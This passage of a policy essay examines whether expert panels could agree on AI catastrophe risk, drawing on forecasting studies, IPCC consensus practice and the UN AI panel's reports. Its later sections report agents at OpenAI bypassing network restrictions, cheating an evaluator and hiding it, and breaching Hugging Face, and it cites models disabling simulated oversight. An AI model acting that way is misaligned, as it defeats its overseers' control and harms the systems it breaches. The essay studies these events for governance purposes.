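Experts also disagree about how fast AI will progress. The median LEAP expert's estimate for this century is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. But this disagreement cannot explain most of the gap in the adversarial collaboration, because both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic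 by 2450. Their forecasts for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

These dates reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard. They saw extinction as the end of a long chain of failures, any of which people might prevent. The concerned group thought of what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and some of them saw *survival* as the outcome that needs many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the other side lacked this last argument. It may be the most important one for a panel, because it determines whether extinction or survival needs explaining.

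Laboratory findings did not resolve the disagreement. One candidate crux was whether, by 2030, at least four peer-reviewed examples would show AI models in different fields pursuing the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts. The median concerned participant thought this 65% likely and the median sceptic 14%, but the answer had no informational value for the median member of either group. One concerned participant thought such behaviour easy to demonstrate. A sceptic who had already reviewed a paper of this kind expected more of them, and concluded that people would not trust AI to act independently. Much of the evidence available to a panel comes from experiments like the one Bengio and colleagues describe, in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. The participants' answers suggest that forty experts could accept another dozen such experiments without agreeing any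 more closely about the danger.

### Whether 2026 narrowed the gap

The sceptics had said that real-world demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. Axios's article on the Delphi study noted the July 2026 news that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. That incident is closer to what the sceptics wanted than a simulated test. But the Delphi experts gave their last answers in November 2025, and the LEAP survey on catastrophe closed on 10 June, so neither study includes reactions to it.

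The LEAP data do show experts and superforecasters moving closer together on how important AI will be. The panel rates the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap between the groups fell by about half. These ratings don't measure expected danger, since someone can expect AI to matter as much as agriculture and still think it safe.

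The groups are also close on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. None of these surveys compares the same people's answers about the deaths of a tenth of humanity before and after the events of 2026, so any claim that disagreement about catastrophe has narrowed is a guess.

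The adversarial collaboration gives some reason to doubt that AI progress would resolve the disagreement. Progress in many capabilities made little difference to either group's forecasts. Whether AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, for instance, shifted the concerned group's median by less than four points and the sceptics' by 0.02 points. Past surprises have not settled the disagreement either. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035. Models reached gold-medal standard in 2025, so the experts were closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years also hold different views on long-term existential risk.

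### Whether the probabilities deserve this much weight

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on these numbers. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers three ways to arrive at a probability. Insurers can count past accidents, but no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough to count. Physicists can sometimes calculate a risk from a tested theory, but nobody has such a theory for AI extinction. The third way is subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess that looks more rigorous than it is because it is expressed as a number. They argue that a good record on elections or wars cannot show that a forecaster can tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented event from a 0.01% chance. They also argue that a government that restricts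 what its citizens may do owes them reasons they can examine, which a private hunch does not provide. They prefer policies that would be worth having across a wide range of risk estimates.

Much of the forecasters' own material supports this view. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom). Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence of forecasting skill concerns geopolitical questions up to two years ahead, while their own question ran to 2100. Wording can also mislead the people who run the surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after the blogger titotal explained an error in how it had framed a question about other panellists' judgements, according to comments on the institute's launch post for LEAP.

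The usual reply is that governments cannot avoid probabilities. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, makes this case in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Policy debates already rest on unstated probabilities, and critics can at least examine an explicit one. A government that lets training continue because the estimates are unreliable has also judged the risk small enough to accept for now. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that those who want to restrict an activity carry the burden of proof, but the unreliability of the estimates does not establish who should bear the consequences of not knowing the risk.

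Another reply is that different methods give similar results. Saeri and colleagues write that their experts' estimates were broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. This agreement is loose, since estimates of 1% and 10% would meet that standard, and the Würzburg modellers' caution about shared mistakes also applies here.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that the estimates are imprecise, and it would be reckless to make a halt depend on whether a panel's estimate was 4% or 6%. Their argument is less persuasive if it means that governments should wait for better numbers, which may never come. It also weakens the case that experts would deadlock. If the estimates are this unreliable, the gap between 0.12% and 20% is poor evidence that the same people could not agree on a question with firmer evidence.

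### From a probability to a finding

Experts who disagree about the probability of catastrophe might still agree on a finding that could start a halt, so pessimists cannot infer deadlock from that disagreement alone.

Under a simple decision rule, a halt is worthwhile if the expected loss it would prevent, *r* × *p* × *L*, is greater than the loss it would cause, *C*. Here *p* is the probability of catastrophe without a halt, *r* is the share of that risk a halt would remove, and *L* is the loss in a catastrophe. The halt is therefore worthwhile if *p* is above a threshold of *C* / (*r* × *L*), and two people who agree on everything except *p* will disagree about the halt only if this threshold lies between their estimates. Suppose a halt would remove half the risk. If the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as large as the loss from a halt, the threshold is 0.2%, so the median sceptic,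 at 0.12%, would vote no and the median concerned participant, at 20%, would vote yes. If it would be 10,000 times as large, the threshold is 0.02% and both would vote yes.

One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy response, and another called 1% a high risk. But the lowest final estimate among the sceptics was one in a million, far below 1%. Panel members would also disagree about the other quantities. A panel could agree on action even if its members' probabilities differed widely, but it could not count on doing so.

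A panel can also make findings about things that have already happened. The question about METR's tests, for instance, will have an answer by the end of 2030. Both sides could then accept the same report of the tests and still be 24 points apart on what it implied for 2100. If a treaty had made that test result its trigger, the panel would not need to resolve the disagreement about 2100.

This moves part of the disagreement to an earlier stage, because governments would have to decide while drafting the treaty that such a result would justify a halt. Their advisers would disagree about that as much as the forecasters did. But governments can bargain, and they can vote for the same clause for different reasons. That is harder for scientists who have to agree on what is true.

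Tying a halt to a panel's findings also makes definitions matter more. In the adversarial collaboration, one concerned participant complained that the forecast about laboratory demonstrations depended so heavily on who judged them that it was essentially meaningless. No decision depended on that forecast, but if a panel's finding could trigger a halt, a member who opposed halting could accept every log from METR's tests and still deny that the model had operated outside the laboratory.

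## The view that consensus would water down the findings

A panel can also avoid deadlock by agreeing on very little. Forty AI experts might produce a text they could all accept, but only by hedging so heavily or leaving out so much that it could never meet the condition for a halt. Critics have already accused the United Nations panel on AI of smoothing over its disagreements, though one report is weak evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a much longer record and has published consensus reports since 1990. Its closest parallel to an AI catastrophe is the possible rapid loss of ice from West Antarctica, a severe risk that scientists understood poorly and could not agree about.

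### How the IPCC agrees on a text

Governments are involved from the start. *Politics of approval* traces their influence through the election of the IPCC's leadership, the approval of each report's outline and the nomination of authors. Scientists then assess the published research. Under an older version of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, experts comment first, then experts and governments comment together, and finally governments comment on the summary. For the 2007 volume on physical science, UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, counted 152 lead authors, more than 650 expert reviewers and over 30,000 written comments. The work took more than three years.

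Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists in the room. They "accept" the chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account without discussing each line, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). Once a chapter is accepted, the scientists can change it only to make minor corrections or to keep it consistent with the summary.

The IPCC's rules leave room for dissent. Lead authors must record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus, according to the IPCC (2024). Governments must make every effort to reach consensus on a report. If they fail, they explain their differing views and can ask to have them recorded, under rules reproduced by the US Environmental Protection Agency (2016). The geographer Mike Hulme notes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that the procedures also allow formal minority reports on the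 summaries, but that participants rarely use them.

Authors also have a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) describes its two scales. One expresses probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The other expresses confidence, which depends on the evidence and on how far experts agree about it, so disagreement lowers confidence by definition. An AI panel using the same scales could call a loss of control "unlikely" with low confidence. A treaty would have to specify whether such a finding counted as reassurance or as a warning.

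### The ice missing from the 2007 range

Most of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and in many places the ground slopes down inland. Floating ice shelves around the edge hold back the glaciers behind them. If warmer air or water destroys a shelf, those glaciers can speed up, and once the ice starts to retreat into deeper water, it may keep retreating. The sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres. The glaciologist John Mercer warned of this in 1978 and added that nobody could know whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

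Kopp and colleagues trace how successive IPCC reports dealt with it.

| Report | Judgement about rapid Antarctic ice loss in the coming century | Treatment in the sea-level projections |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | "Unlikely" | Left out |
| 1995 | Likelihood of a major rise by 2100 "low" | Left out |
| 2001 | "Very unlikely" | Left out |
| 2007 | Likelihood of faster ice flow could not be assessed | Recent rate of flow assumed to continue |
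| 2013 | Probably no more than several tenths of a metre extra (medium confidence) | Caveat beside the main range |
| 2021 | With other processes, could add more than a metre by 2100 under high emissions | Separate low-confidence case |

New observations ended the early confidence. In early 2002, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula disintegrated within about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it then sped up. Existing ice-sheet models could not reproduce the collapse or the glaciers' loss of support. Some experts thought the faster changes seen in parts of Antarctica were temporary, but many West Antarctic specialists began to rethink the future of the region's ice sheet.

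According to Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, the 2007 authors had at least four ways to handle this. They could use the old models and explain the models' faults, publish several rough estimates and say how credible each was, or present their total as a probable lower bound. They chose a fourth option, which was to add up the contributions they knew how to calculate, such as warming seawater and melting mountain glaciers, and assume that the ice sheets would keep flowing at their recent rate. This gave a projected rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s.

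The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* disclosed the omission. The column heading in the summary table stated that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text added that if the flow increased in proportion to global temperature, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres, and that "larger values cannot be excluded".

Even so, the new range looked more reassuring than the old one. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) complained that policymakers anchor on such numbers and overlook the extreme possibilities outside them. In extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they note that the upper end was lower than in 2001 and the uncertainty apparently smaller, just after observations had given scientists more reason to worry. But according to an IPCC footnote, the 2001 figures ran to 2100, slightly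 later than the new ones, and would have given similar ranges if uncertainty had been treated the same way. That also means the alarming observations had hardly affected the headline number.

### What planners did with the caveats

Some readers understood the 2007 warning. A British assessment in 2009 added the estimates for faster ice flow to the IPCC's range and compared its own high-end scenario with the result. Kopp and colleagues write that others may have planned with the published range alone, but they do not show how many did.

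They have firmer evidence about the 2013 report, which included a caveat about Antarctic collapse in the chapter text, the chapter's table and the summary's table. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on the report's numbers and had no IPCC author to help interpret them. Four of the five tried to allow for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one gave the IPCC's caveat as the reason. Four also read the "likely" range as having a 90% chance of containing the true value, and none read it as about 66%, which is what the IPCC meant. These were specialists writing for coastal planners, so diplomats looking for the sentence that would trigger a halt could easily make similar mistakes.

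The 2021 report presented the contested science separately. Its main range included only processes in which the authors had at least medium confidence. A separate low-confidence case drew on a survey of expert judgement and on a single ice-sheet model in which tall ice cliffs collapse into the sea. In the summary's graph, this case appears as a dashed line labelled a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". According to the accompanying text, which RealClimate quotes, sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 under very high emissions "cannot be ruled out". The label is slightly misleading, since the IPCC also uses "low-likelihood" for outcomes whose probability is not well known, as was the case here.

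The experts still disagreed. For the year 2300, the model with collapsing cliffs gave a sea level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres under very high emissions, while the other methods gave 1.7 to 6.3 metres. Those ranges do not overlap, much like the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI. The IPCC published the severe case anyway, because the new format did not require the experts to agree on how probable it was.

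Suppose governments had promised to take emergency measures if the IPCC projected a possible sea-level rise of more than 1.5 metres by 2100. The 2007 report would not have triggered them, because the top of its range was 79 centimetres, even with 20 centimetres added for faster ice flow. In the 2021 report, the main range also stayed below the threshold, but a low-confidence projection, shown as a dashed line, exceeded it. Whether that report triggered the measures would have depended on whether the promise counted low-confidence findings. An AI treaty that excluded such findings would leave out most of what experts can currently say about catastrophe.

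### Bargaining, caution and omission

People who complain about weak consensus texts tend to confuse three different causes: governments bargaining over the wording, scientists understating alarming results, and panels leaving out whatever they cannot agree on. A remedy for one of these may not fix the others.

Bargaining between governments is the most visible way that consensus can water down findings. Velasco and colleagues write that one cost of the IPCC's design is that governments may influence what its summaries emphasise or soften. *Politics of approval* describes the approval session as governments' last chance to contain or elevate the meaning of the findings. But bargaining does not explain the 2007 sea-level range. The scientists writing the chapter had already decided not to forecast changes in ice flow, and the summary repeated their decision.

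Oppenheimer and colleagues describe that decision as an omission and argue that the drive for consensus often leads panels to set aside poorly understood processes. Their other examples include the carbon that thawing permafrost might release. They compare the ice models with early ozone models that missed the reactions on cloud particles. Their article is a short opinion piece in *Science* based on selected cases, and it does not measure how often consensus has this effect. A letter in the same journal, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of the article's statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC authors to understate the risk.

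For *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed the people involved in the decision and analysed IPCC documents. They found that new data had done most to break up the earlier consensus, but that the way the IPCC selected authors and divided them among chapters had also made agreement harder. The climatologist Judith Curry (2012) reproduces long extracts in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, including two findings that complicate the usual criticism. None of the interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, and another IPCC group, which was writing about the impacts of climate change, did publish a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and stated its confidence in it. The IPCC could therefore have handled the disagreement differently under the same rules. O'Reilly and colleagues studied only one decision and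 acknowledge that finding out which approach serves governments better would require many more cases.

Brysse and colleagues make the broadest claim, that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with observations. The 2001 report, for instance, had projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. They also interviewed ozone and ice-sheet researchers between 2008 and 2011. One of them, Jonathan Shanklin, who had helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that climate scientists' own best guesses for many scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's reports.

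Brysse and colleagues attribute this to the norms of science, under which scientists are rewarded for restraint and punished more for a false alarm than for missing a real danger. They concede that their evidence allows other explanations. The comparisons cover a small share of all climate projections, and the projections often matched what happened. The first IPCC report's temperature projections were too high. Interviews can show that some scientists felt cautious, but not how much their caution changed a published number. The three studies are also less independent than they look, because Michael Oppenheimer is an author of all of them.

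A panel whose reports need no government approval would remove only the first cause. Tony Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the United Nations panel on AI has no assembly of member states to set its procedures or approve its reports, and that its co-chairs and vice-chairs decide how it works. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding it, but richer countries strongly opposed any such role. Other outside interests remain, since four of its forty members work mainly for large American technology companies.

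Panels would still leave out contested points wherever their members have to agree on a text. This may be a greater problem for AI, because nearly the whole question of catastrophe is contested, whereas the 2007 report could still add up the contributions from seawater, glaciers and surface melting.

An AI panel's caution is harder to predict. Brysse and colleagues trace some of scientists' caution to geology, where researchers long distrusted explanations based on sudden catastrophes and resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. AI research has no such tradition, and several of its best-known figures publicly give high probabilities of human extinction. But Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups are more prone to caution than individuals, and a panel member who speaks freely in an interview may be more careful when wording a finding that would lead to the shutdown of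 an industry.

### Overstatement, approval and trust

Consensus procedures can let overstatements through. In its 2007 volume on impacts, the IPCC stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, a date with no sound scientific source. The IPCC acknowledged the mistake in January 2010, and the world's science academies reviewed its procedures later that year. The claim was in a long regional chapter that had passed expert and government review. It was not in the summary that governments approved line by line. This is some evidence that close scrutiny helps, but one case can't show that line-by-line approval would have caught the error.

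Sir John Houghton, who led the IPCC's work on physical science, maintained that governments had never changed a summary for political or ideological reasons. Social scientists increasingly dispute this, according to *Governmental approval*. The 2021 summary suggests a more moderate conclusion, since the dashed curve and the warning about 2 metres both survived line-by-line review by governments. Defenders of government approval also argue that officials' questions force scientists to replace vague sentences with clear ones.

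Approval also helps with a halt because once governments have approved a statement, they are generally expected not to question it in other negotiations, especially the UN climate talks. A government that has accepted the sentence "this system could evade its developers' control" would find it awkward to reject it when the halt clause takes effect. An independent panel can write a stronger sentence, but governments have not committed to accepting it.

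A well-known example of the argument that caution earns trust comes from ozone research. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, after measuring high levels of chlorine monoxide there. The chemistry was right, but the late winter was warmer than expected, so the necessary cloud particles did not form and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, the Arctic did develop a hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica.

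Brysse and colleagues think the episode shows how scientists learn from criticism to stay quiet, and they ask what credibility is for if scientists never use it to give a warning. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, respond to the fear of crying wolf by arguing that reticence is more than a question of style. Both points are fair, but neither shows that a panel would keep its influence after a mistaken halt, which would be far more damaging than an embarrassing press release.

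Some critics of consensus have defended the IPCC's slow procedures. In August 2024 a United Nations brief, *The latest science on present-day impacts and future projections of sea-level rise*, reported growing alarm among scientists that the sea could rise much further and sooner than previously thought. *UN sea-level report misinterprets already-stark IPCC assessment* (Kopp, Drijfhout and colleagues, 2024), a reply whose seventeen signatories included Oppenheimer and O'Reilly, called the brief's account of recent research unbalanced. Oppenheimer and O'Reilly wanted the report to include contested possibilities, but through a full assessment.

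### Whether a panel should seek consensus at all

Philosophers have asked whether agreement deserves the authority that panels claim for it. Houghton gave the traditional answer in the IPCC's first report. He acknowledged that the authors had been unable to accommodate a minority of opinions, but he called the assessment authoritative because most authors and reviewers agreed. If evidence leads competent people to the same conclusion, their agreement is a sign that they have followed the evidence.

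John Beatty and Alfred Moore object that when a panel is required to agree, its agreement is a less reliable sign of what its members think. As Hulme summarises their 2010 argument, members who want to protect the group's authority may agree too early and conceal legitimate differences. In their view, a panel's authority should come from a fair process in which dissenters get a proper hearing. Courts and parliaments work this way, since people generally accept a majority ruling even when they know that some judges dissented.

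Miriam Solomon, a philosopher of science and medicine, is more sceptical of consensus itself. She regards dissent as a normal part of good science and warns that discussion can make a group's judgement worse when members keep their doubts to themselves. She argued that medical consensus conferences usually met after researchers had settled the main question, so they publicised an agreement more than they created one. If that pattern held for AI, a consensus panel would call for a halt only after most of the field wanted one, which could be too late.

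Some philosophers would also keep consensus but set stricter conditions for it. Boaz Miller, whom Hulme cites, proposes three conditions under which agreement indicates knowledge: the experts share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence point the same way, and the people who agree come from diverse backgrounds. The United Nations panel on AI, with forty members from many regions and disciplines, has a good chance of meeting the last condition. It would struggle to meet the first on catastrophe risks, because its members would interpret the same laboratory results so differently. Under Miller's conditions, a panel can therefore be reliable on some questions and not on others.

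## The view that a panel can agree if it is asked narrower questions

Experts who cannot agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe may agree on much of the relevant evidence. Optimists about scientific panels would therefore ask them what AI systems have done, how that behaviour could lead to serious harm and whether existing safeguards can prevent it, rather than ask for an overall verdict. Panel members can check their answers to these questions against the same records, so their assumptions about the distant future matter less.

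Careful wording also makes agreement easier. One member may put the chance of catastrophe at one in eight and another at one in a thousand. Both can still accept that people could lose control of a system that had the ability, propensity and opportunity to escape their control, because this statement doesn't include a probability. They can probably also agree that nobody has a method that guarantees control, since a sceptic can believe that and still think disaster is very unlikely.

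Researchers find it easier still to agree on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) came out of a May 2026 meeting. It updates the previous year's list, partly because companies are deploying more capable AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards goals with little human oversight. But someone can support research into a danger without believing it is close. Two international panels have had to describe the danger itself, so their reports are a better test of whether panels can agree.

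### A report with one person responsible

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. Bengio chose the writers and had the final say on the wording. The United Nations and each government that had attended the summit nominated advisers, who commented on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat had to seek consensus among the advisers. If that failed, Bengio decided, and any adviser who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice last updated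 in July 2025, repeats that the report can include dissenting views.

No adviser can block a sentence under these rules, which removes the deadlock that pessimists fear. But a government that dislikes a finding can dismiss it as the chair's opinion. Wright (2026) notes in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* that Bengio has urged the AI industry to adopt the precautionary principle, which would make that dismissal easier for a government that opposed a halt.

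The 2026 edition describes a somewhat more collective process. Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team, led by the chair, jointly had full discretion over the content, and that the national advisers gave only technical feedback. They list China, but not the United States, among the countries and organisations that nominated an adviser.

The report's contributors hold strongly opposed views. Hinton, who has put the chance of catastrophe at about 50%, was a senior adviser. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have rejected such numbers as a basis for policy, yet Narayanan was also a senior adviser and Kapoor was in the writing group. None of them necessarily endorses the whole report, but the fact that they worked on the same account of the evidence supports the case for narrower questions.

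On loss of control, the executive summary is fairly definite: "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks." It adds that systems are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Testers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities, which makes the quoted statement less reassuring.

The report describes disagreement about loss of control mainly as a feature of the wider field and says little about how its own contributors divide. The introduction acknowledges that they "differ on some points". It names one belief they share, that constructive and transparent scientific discussion is necessary if people are to benefit from AI and reduce its risks, but no treaty could use that belief as a trigger.

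### Forty members and no decision rule

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members, with the United States voting against. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the members were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, and no more than two share a nationality. They serve in a personal capacity. At their first meeting they elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Euronews (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all states engage on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity.

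The panel's mandate would make it hard for governments to use the panel to trigger a halt. Members assess opportunities, risks and impacts, but they may not prescribe policy, and they cover only non-military uses of AI. They could report that a type of system had escaped its developer's control, but could not advise governments to stop training it. They also could not assess a military programme, which may be what rival governments most want someone to watch. The panel's website nevertheless describes it as an early-warning system.

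The founding resolution also has no rule for settling disagreements. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text out of political expediency. Before the resolution passed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed that the AI panel aim for consensus, fall back on a two-thirds majority and publish notes of dissent.

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July. In the report's disclaimer, they claim a "broad consensus" and describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning not unanimous. The United Nations report warns that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gives two main routes to catastrophe: people with little expertise could use AI maliciously, for example in biotechnology or cyberattacks,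 and highly autonomous systems could escape control. According to the United Nations, Bengio said at the launch that science could not currently guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grew.

The word "may" probably made this warning acceptable to all forty members, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can accept it as readily as someone who puts it at 25%. For the same reason, a government can't tell from it how likely the members think a catastrophe is. Elsewhere the panel states more definitely that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". A critic could try to refute that statement by producing such a method, and a treaty could refer to the statement.

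The panel was also willing to present conflicting evidence. On jobs, it cited American data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, and Danish data showing almost no effect. It could then suggest that different institutions explained the difference. Such comparisons are harder to make for catastrophic risks, because experts disagree mostly about what will happen and have few conflicting measurements to compare.

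### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In September 2026 the panel issued its first thematic brief, a shorter report on a single issue. It covered a real incident, so members could start from what had already happened.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* summarises those events. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Wright reports that the agents had organised themselves into hierarchies, although their assigned task seemed harmless.

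The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research, and did not investigate the incident itself. This let it publish on 21 September, less than three months after the activity ended, but also made it dependent on what the companies chose to reveal.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory. In his view, the agents had goals their developers did not intend, were able to pursue them, and were in a setting that let them do so. The panel drew the more ordinary immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were improving more slowly than capabilities. Its graver concern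 was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The panel wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and that safeguards designed today might fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one. It also refused to treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would stay controllable. It argued that stopping the agents on this occasion did not show that people could stop more capable ones. The brief's firmest conclusion, as Wright quotes it, was that the severity of such events means "risk management requires far greater attention and resources".

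The brief also discusses legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, the use of AI to monitor agents, and emergency procedures for shutting a system down or cutting off its tools. Wright writes that the panel "called for" these measures, but the panel presents the approaches it reviewed as options for decision-makers, not recommendations. If readers treat options as demands, panel members who want to stay out of policy may resist even listing them.

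Whether the incident counted as a loss of control depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues use the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The agents at OpenAI don't meet that definition, because people stopped them. The panel's brief uses a broader definition, which requires only that people cannot reliably control the system. The incident comes much closer to meeting that one, since the agents got past the constraints OpenAI had set. Bengio helped produce both definitions within a year, and two treaties that each adopted a different one could lead to opposite results from the same facts.

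Panel members presented the brief in New York on 21 September. A reporter asked about recent warnings, including one from Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee, that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Ressa complained that people had long talked about AI risk as if it either meant the end of everything or did not matter.

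Bengio distinguished between what scientists know about AI risks and what they have only "plausibly extrapolated" from that evidence, where experts still disagree. The brief likewise separates what the incident showed from where the same mechanisms might lead in more capable agents. A finding that agents had broken into another company's systems would count as known, but a finding that their successors could cause a catastrophe would be an extrapolation, as would most of the reasons for wanting a halt.

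### Smoothed disagreement and a contested case

Soon after the preliminary report appeared, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it in Tech Policy Press. They wrote that the panel's mandate requires it to document disagreement as well as consensus, but its report smooths over the differences and never states its threshold for consensus. They also asked why catastrophic risk received so much more attention than the harms of existing AI, and why a panel that criticised developers for testing their own systems relied so heavily on evidence from developers. They want the panel to publish its rules for reaching conclusions, records of its deliberations, and competing views with a stated level of confidence in each. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so she does not oppose the idea itself.

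The critics' point about the threshold is hard to answer. A "broad consensus" on a panel of forty might mean that 39 members agreed or that 25 did, and a government deciding whether to halt would care about the difference. The critics have less evidence that the panel smoothed over disagreements. Nobody outside the panel can tell whether members hid strong disagreements or simply found wording that suited them, though better records would settle this.

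The September brief is more open about disagreement. It acknowledges that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others think these outcomes highly unlikely, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of their likelihood. But like the Safety Report, it describes disagreement across the field and does not report how the panel's own members divide.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, also object to the choice of the OpenAI incident for the first brief. They argue that the panel made a familiar failure of security and corporate oversight look like a new technical problem by choosing a case about AI agents and analysing it as a potential loss of control. In their view, the system worked as it was built to, and it took harmful shortcuts because OpenAI gave it a fixed goal, removed the legitimate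 ways of reaching it and enforced few limits. They would hold companies legally liable, which would not require accepting a disputed theory about extinction.

Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel for treating the agents' written reasoning as if it revealed human motives. For example, the brief describes agents as willingly giving up a reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues regard the agents' reasoning only as plausible output, given the training data and the context.

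The panel had anticipated some of this. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which results from companies' choices about training, testing and deployment. The press release lists neglected cybersecurity as the first lesson. The brief also discusses liability, but warns that it may be hard to prove what caused a harm or what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses would be too large for one firm to cover.

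The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI could have been careless in containing agents that its training had led to pursue unwanted goals. Alignment researchers also fear systems that pursue an assigned goal by any available route, so it is only partly reassuring that the agents did what their makers built them to do. But the explanations imply different remedies. If poor security was the main cause, OpenAI could fix its networks and continue training. If current training methods tend to produce such agents, training more capable ones would increase the danger, which is a reason to halt. The critics and the panel agree on most of what happened but still disagree about this, so asking about mechanisms instead of probabilities does not remove the dispute.

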